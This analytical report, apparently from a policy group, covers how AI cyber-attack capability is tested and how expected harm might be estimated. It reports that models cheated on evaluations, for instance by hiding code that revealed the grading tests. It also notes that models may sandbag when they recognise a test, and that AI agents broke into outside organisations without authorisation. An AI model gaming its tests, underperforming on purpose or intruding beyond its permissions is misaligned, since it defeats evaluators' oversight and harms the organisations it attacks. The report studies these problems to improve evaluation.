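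These are rates of attempted cheating, and a failed attempt doesn't raise a score. AISI reviews records by hand before it publishes a capability result and knows of no successful cheating in those results. That is good evidence, but it covers only cheating that reviewers can recognise. The records are also too long for people to read in full. If each of GPT-5.4's 475 runs had used 2.5 million tokens, that model's records alone would exceed a billion tokens. Reviewers therefore need AI to find suspicious passages, and AISI says its monitor may miss some. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has built a similar tool to search its old test records for cheating.

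METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on how testers treat cheating. Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. For example, in its interim answers, it hid code that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its final answer. METR (2026) calculated Sol's 50 per cent horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
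|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

None of these ways of counting a cheating run is clearly right. Counting it as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as a success measures the wrong skill. Leaving such runs out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

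Counting cheating as failure is also odd in hacking tests, because an agent that breaks into the scoring system has shown that it can break into a system, even though it failed the exercise. An assessment of the danger should take such a run into account, even though the score should exclude it.

A model that recognises a test may also underperform, deliberately or otherwise, so a low score does not prove that it lacks the skill.

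### Forecasts that were too low

AISI's forecasts of how fast models would improve have erred on the low side. Its November 2025 trend looked too slow by February, and models beat the February trend in April. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress in 2026 was faster than the institute forecast, even though the institute kept raising its forecasts throughout the year. If evaluators understood how fast models were improving, their forecasts should have been too high about as often as too low.

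The clearest forecasting error was on Zero Energy, which AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve. GPT-6 Astra, released only five months after the first model to finish The Last Ones, solved it.

AISI's forecast should be judged somewhat leniently, because it was for the network as designed, and the router mistake made the network easier to attack. Nobody knows whether the models would have solved the intended version before the end of the year. The misses are also not independent, since the same burst of progress in 2026 caused most of them. They don't show that the next forecast will also be too low, especially if AISI has learned from them.

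The time it takes to build a test makes this kind of miss likely. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it slightly more than doubles in the five months needed to build a range like Zero Energy, and if it doubles every three months, it more than triples. Designers who aim for a test twice as hard as today's best model can manage may therefore finish one that the next model can solve. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing "no evidence" that the acceleration will slow down. That fairly describes the data so far, but the same data offered little basis for predicting the jump in April.

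### What safer testing costs

A test of dangerous skills is dangerous if the agent can reach real systems. AISI allowed internet access in the July test in which agents targeted real people, because it wanted conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It switched off the developers' filters for a similar reason. On 1 October AISI described the security changes it had since made to its tests and the work that remained. It ran Zero Energy entirely offline and monitored the models' actions separately to keep them within the test.

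Keeping an agent offline makes the test less realistic. A real attacker's agent can look up a manual, download a tool or use an exploit published that morning, so an offline score probably understates what the tested agent could do. But an offline agent also can't search the internet for the solution, so the score is easier to trust as a measure of the agent's own skill. Evaluators could restore some of the realism by adding a saved library of manuals and standard tools to the test environment, after checking it for answers. The agent still couldn't rent a server or read anything published since the library was saved.

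Switching off the filters is harder to avoid. If a model fails a test with them on, the failure might show only that a filter blocked it, and an attacker who got past the filter could use the skill the test had missed. While the filters are off, the enclosure and the people watching it have to provide the protection. AISI says checking for cheating already delays its results, and it worries that evaluators under pressure to keep up with new releases may not have time to check properly.

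### What a better test would need

The most obvious need is for harder tasks. Irregular's FrontierCyber uses existing products, which avoids the months needed to build tasks, and new versions of those products supply new tasks. Astra solved none of FrontierCyber's hardest challenges. But nobody knows whether a given product has a flaw that anyone could find, so a failure may mean either that the model is weak or that the product is sound. If no person has solved a task, there is also no human completion time from which to calculate a time horizon.

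A better test would also include defenders. In April AISI announced plans for ranges with active monitoring, software that detects intruders on each machine, and responses in real time. Zero Energy had the software, but nobody responded to its alerts. Human defenders would make the test more realistic, but they are expensive and learn from one run to the next, which makes later runs harder for the attacker. AI defenders behave more consistently and cost less, though they may miss things a person would notice, or notice things a person would miss. A useful compromise would be to run most attacks against AI defenders and a few against people, and to publish how far each intruder got before a defender tried to stop it.

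People should attack the same networks as the models, under the same rules. The 20 hours an expert is supposed to need for The Last Ones is an estimate. Timing several experts could show how long it actually takes and how often people fail.

Scores would be more informative if evaluators reported them at several token budgets. AISI and Irregular suggest also calculating the cost per success at each budget. That cost is very high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish, falls as successes become more common, and rises again when extra tokens only prolong runs that would fail anyway. Its lowest point indicates roughly what an attacker who knew the agent well would choose to spend.

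Rare successes take many runs to rule out. To be 95 per cent confident that a model breaks into a network less than 5 per cent of the time, an evaluator needs to see it fail 59 times in a row, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. At the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, 59 runs would cost about $10,000, though failed runs may cost more because they continue until the budget runs out. AISI has published a tool, optstop, that stops repeating a test once the result is precise enough and uses the remaining runs on tests whose results are still uncertain. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than the time it takes to build a range. To have the next range ready when it is needed, AISI would have to start building it before any model had solved the current one.

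## From capability to likely harm

Even if AISI could measure exactly what share of company networks a model can break into, a government could not work out how much harm to expect, because it would not know how many people will try, how often somebody will stop them, or how much damage each successful attack will do. For this reason, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) criticises AI companies' usual practice of tying safeguards to capability scores. A company that never estimates the risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce it.

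### Four factors

One way to write the expected harm in a year is as a product:

harm = N × E × U × D

N is the number of attempts, E is the chance that an attempt gets in, U is the chance that nobody stops the intruder in time, and D is the average damage when the intruder isn't stopped in time. Murray and colleagues use nearly the same breakdown, but split N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, and combine E and U.

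| Factor | What people have measured | What they have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| N, attempts | Attacks that victims detect or AI companies see on their own accounts | Attacks with privately run open models, and how many new attackers cheap tools attract |
| E, entry | Results on simulated networks and a few real campaigns | Success against ordinary companies |
| U, not stopped | A few contests against AI defenders | How the newest models fare against a good security team |
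| D, damage | Costs that victims report | The cost of an attack larger than any so far |

Tests of skill mostly help estimate E. For attacks that nobody orders, N depends on how likely the models are to launch them and on how many agents can reach real systems, rather than on criminals' plans.

The factors also depend on one another. If E rises, attacks become more profitable, so N probably rises too. A very large N can overwhelm the people who respond to break-ins, which raises U, but it also gives defenders more chances to learn the attackers' methods.

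The victims who are easiest to attack may also have the least to lose. Suppose 90 per cent of targets are small firms. An agent gets into half of them, completes its attack in 80 per cent of those break-ins, and causes a loss of $100,000 each time. The other 10 per cent are large companies. The agent gets into 5 per cent of them, completes its attack in 10 per cent of those break-ins, and causes a loss of $50 million each time. The expected loss is then $61,000 per attempt. Averaging each factor over all the targets and multiplying the averages would give $1.7 million, about 28 times too much.

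### How modest doubts multiply

The values below are illustrative and describe a year of AI-run attacks on organisations. None of the ranges is unusually wide for this subject. The range for entry, for instance, is close to what the known ARTEX campaigns achieved.

| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Chance of entry | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| Chance of not being stopped | 20% | 80% | 4 |
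| Damage if not stopped | $50,000 | $1 million | 20 |
| Expected harm | $20 million | $80 billion | 4,000 |

AI-run attacks would be a minor nuisance at the low end of the range, but at the high end they would cost as much each year as several of the worst cyberattacks in history. A perfect test of skill that established the chance of entry would narrow this range only by a factor of five, leaving the high end 800 times the low end.

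The extremes are unlikely, because all four guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. If each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and each follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 per cent range for the total is about $150 million to $11 billion, a factor of 76. But the errors are probably not independent. If the newest models are better than we think, they may get in more often, escape notice more often and attract more users. The real range therefore lies somewhere between this one and the full range between the extremes.

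### Attempts to put in real numbers

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. They started from a world total of $500 billion, divided it among ten kinds of attack, and judged how much AI would increase the number of attempts and, for some kinds, the chance of success. They left the damage per successful attack unchanged.

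The starting figure comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research group GovAI. Earlier estimates ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Lukosiute and colleagues scaled up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals to the whole world. Each gave about $200 billion, and they added $100 billion for spending on security. Their 90 per cent range is $100 billion to $1 trillion. That uncertainty alone would put Anterola and colleagues' answer anywhere between $14 billion and $136 billion.

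Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that most of the other inputs are their own guesses. They chose the values for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, so the split is not independent evidence of where the losses occur. They also count each kind separately, although a password stolen in one attack may enable the next. They leave out what defenders gain from AI. About 73 per cent of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and other common crimes, against which the team thinks AI defences are most mature. If defenders offset three quarters of that 73 per cent, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

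Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts to estimate the factors for one kind of ransomware attack. The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chances of success. The team also had a language model play the part of several experts. The human experts' estimates of the added risk were much higher than the model's, in places more than ten times as high. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but hope that publishing them will help experts see where they disagree.

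### Why damage is the hardest factor

An average can depend heavily on events that are missing from the record. Suppose ordinary attacks cost $1 billion every year, and one attack every ten years costs $50 billion. The long-run average is $6 billion a year, but in nine years out of ten an observer would see only $1 billion.

NotPetya was one such event. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread by itself to companies around the world and made their computers unusable. The White House put the losses at more than $10 billion. Merck, FedEx, Saint-Gobain and Maersk together reported losses of nearly $2 billion.

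In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending its customers a faulty update, which it withdrew 78 minutes later. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, cites an estimate of $5.4 billion in direct losses to the 500 largest American companies alone. The crashed machines kept their data, so engineers could repair them, but an attacker who controlled such an update could have erased that data.

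In both cases the victims had little in common except a piece of software. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous break-in every year. If the break-ins are independent, about ten companies suffer one each year, and insurers and repair teams can plan for that. If instead all 1,000 depend on one supplier, which has a 1 per cent chance of being taken over by an attacker, the average is still ten a year, but most years have none and about one year in 100 has 1,000. Cloud services create the same dependence, although the supplier can also fix a flaw for all its customers at once.

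Insurers and central banks use scenarios to estimate losses from events that have not happened. In 2023 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies imagined an attack that disrupts payments around the world. They considered three levels of severity and estimated that the attack would reduce economic output over five years by $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion.

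*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020), by Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is narrower. It uses real payment records to model a day on which one of the five most active American banks can receive payments but not send them. Money builds up at that bank while others run short, and the shortage affects 38 per cent of the network on average. The payment records make this study more informative than the Lloyd's total about how damage spreads, but neither study shows how likely an attacker is to cause the first failure.

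According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, which summarises a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, a catastrophic attack on the American grid would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is four orders of magnitude more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused. The Ukrainian blackout that Saxe described left 200,000 people without power for four hours, or 800,000 person-hours. A week without power for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours, about 21,000 times as much.

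Ordinary crime has so far cost far more than disasters, although rare events dominate the forecasts. NotPetya's $10 billion is only 2 per cent of the $500 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate for a single year, and their estimate leaves out business interruption, which made up much of NotPetya's cost. Extreme losses seem to be growing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund finding that the most extreme losses were four times as large as in 2017.

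### What the record leaves out

Better records would narrow some of these ranges, but many victims keep attacks secret to protect their reputations. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion, or about 3 per cent of the estimated world total. This comparison exaggerates how much goes unreported, because most of the complaints come from Americans and the world total includes spending on security. Even so, Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI's figure only as a lower bound.

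British figures have a similar gap. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, supported the victims in 337 cases and rated 80 of those nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Its warning service told 8,500 organisations that they might have an intruder. That is more than four times the number of reports, although many of the warnings may have been false alarms.

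When a victim does come forward, proving that AI took part is difficult. The victim's logs record commands, and a command looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used Anthropic's own investigations to sort a year of real attacks by method, but no developer has such records when attackers run open models privately. Investigators can sometimes recognise an agent by its mistakes. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance found that OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face issued malformed and pointless commands. But this method works best on the clumsiest agents and will become less useful as models improve.

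Some break-ins go unnoticed. Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations as early as April 2026, but the company discovered this only in late July, when the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search its records. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official quoted by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, pointed out that Anthropic found the attacks because it started looking, and that "we actually have no idea how widespread autonomous AI hacking is". TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

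A duty to report incidents and near misses would help. Britain is only considering one, and Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complains in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that it might apply to the operators of essential services but not to AI companies. A duty limited to operators would miss the cases that only the AI company can see.

Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too poor to reveal a gradual rise caused by AI. A 20 per cent increase would add $100 billion a year, but it would be undetectable because the estimate of the total could be off by several hundred billion. They suggest watching for narrower signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software and changes in whom fraud gangs hire.

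### What the absence of a catastrophe proves

No cyberattack has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale of these scenarios. Even if attackers had not changed, twenty years without one would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the yearly chance was no higher than 14 per cent.

Attackers' abilities have changed a great deal, so most of those years provide little evidence about the newest models. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that these models have raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 20 per cent or have left it at 1 per cent. The eight months without a catastrophe since Mythos Preview appeared should lower that person's confidence in the higher figure only from 50 to 46 per cent.

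Past warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" did not come true, partly because people could fall back on manual operation and governments feared retaliation. Better hacking removes neither obstacle. The absence of such an attack is therefore still decent evidence about what states with skilled hackers choose to do in peacetime, but it is poor evidence about people who always wanted to cause such damage but lacked the skill, and about AI agents that nobody ordered to attack.

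### What experts have judged

Published judgements often answer different questions, so they disagree less than they seem to. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found strong evidence that criminals and states were using AI in attacks, but left open whether this had made attacks more numerous or more severe. According to TechInformed, the report also found that AI could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people. That finding is out of date, because Mythos Preview finished a 32-step attack two months later, but the overall harm is still uncertain.

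For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. Those who rated the risk from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks gave, on average, a 21 per cent chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, or 12 per cent if governments and companies took practical precautions. The category also covers biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons, so the chance for hacking alone should be lower.

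"Catastrophic" in this survey meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If AI raised the cost of cybercrime by 4 per cent a year above the present $500 billion, the extra losses would reach $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. An expert thinking of such gradual losses could reasonably give a much higher probability than one thinking of a million deaths. In forecasting tournaments that asked about far deadlier events, in one case 800 million deaths, forecasters put the chance at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030.

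British officials have mostly judged whether attacks will succeed, not how much harm they will do. In its 2025 assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC considered it "highly likely" that AI tools would give more states and groups the means to break into networks. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means a chance of roughly 80 to 90 per cent. Peter Haigh later said that the newest models could "perhaps likely" compromise some share of British company networks. This is much less precise, because "perhaps likely" is not on the official scale and the share could be 1 per cent or 40. Haigh still advised organisations that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, according to Help Net Security.

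The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, went further and called a breach of Britain's defences by AI agents "likely, if not inevitable". He could be right even if such a breach did little harm, as seems to have been the case in Australia. Irregular judged that hostile use of GPT-6 Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". These judgements are all consistent with van der Merwe's point that a national blackout would take far more than a successful break-in.

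### Should governments plan for the worst case?

One reason to take precautions before there is proof of harm is that even an unlikely loss can have a large expected cost. A 1 per cent yearly chance of the $3.5 trillion loss in the Lloyd's scenario is an expected loss of $35 billion a year, even if it never happens in most people's lifetimes. Precautions also take time, so if a country waits for proof before replacing old hospital computers, its hospitals may be attacked before the new ones are in place. Ollie Whitehouse made a similar point about runaway agents in a statement for the NCSC, warning that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough".

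Critics reply that anyone can invent a worst case, and that multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss will justify almost any policy. Precautions also cause harm. Hurried software updates have been linked to outages, the American order against Claude Fable 5 took a tool away from defenders, and Britain's benefits department interrupted its services to contain an intruder. Attention to spectacular attacks can also draw money away from defending against common ones. According to ITPro, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's report began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account.

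The last criticism has a good answer. Tested backups, separated networks and many other precautions limit the damage from both ordinary ransomware gangs and superhuman AI agents, so a government has reason to pay for them even if it doubts the worst case.

Restricting the models themselves is harder to justify by worst-case reasoning, because restrictions have immediate drawbacks and bring few benefits if the danger turns out to be small. Such reasoning also doesn't settle which way to act. A government that fears a devastating attack might keep the best models from the public, or it might equally want every bank and power company to have them first. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, leans towards the second course. It says that costs may favour attackers and that it is essential for defenders to adopt frontier models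 quickly to find and fix flaws.

Supporters of restrictions can reply that a delay is temporary, while an open release cannot be undone. This is a strong argument against publishing a dangerous model's parameters, but a weaker one against letting vetted defenders use the model under supervision.

Even if the two sides agreed on the size of the loss, they would still need to know how much a restriction reduces the chance of a catastrophe. A restriction that costs $10 billion a year pays for itself against a $3.5 trillion catastrophe if it lowers the yearly chance by about 0.3 percentage points. No test or incident record available today could show whether a policy had achieved that reduction.
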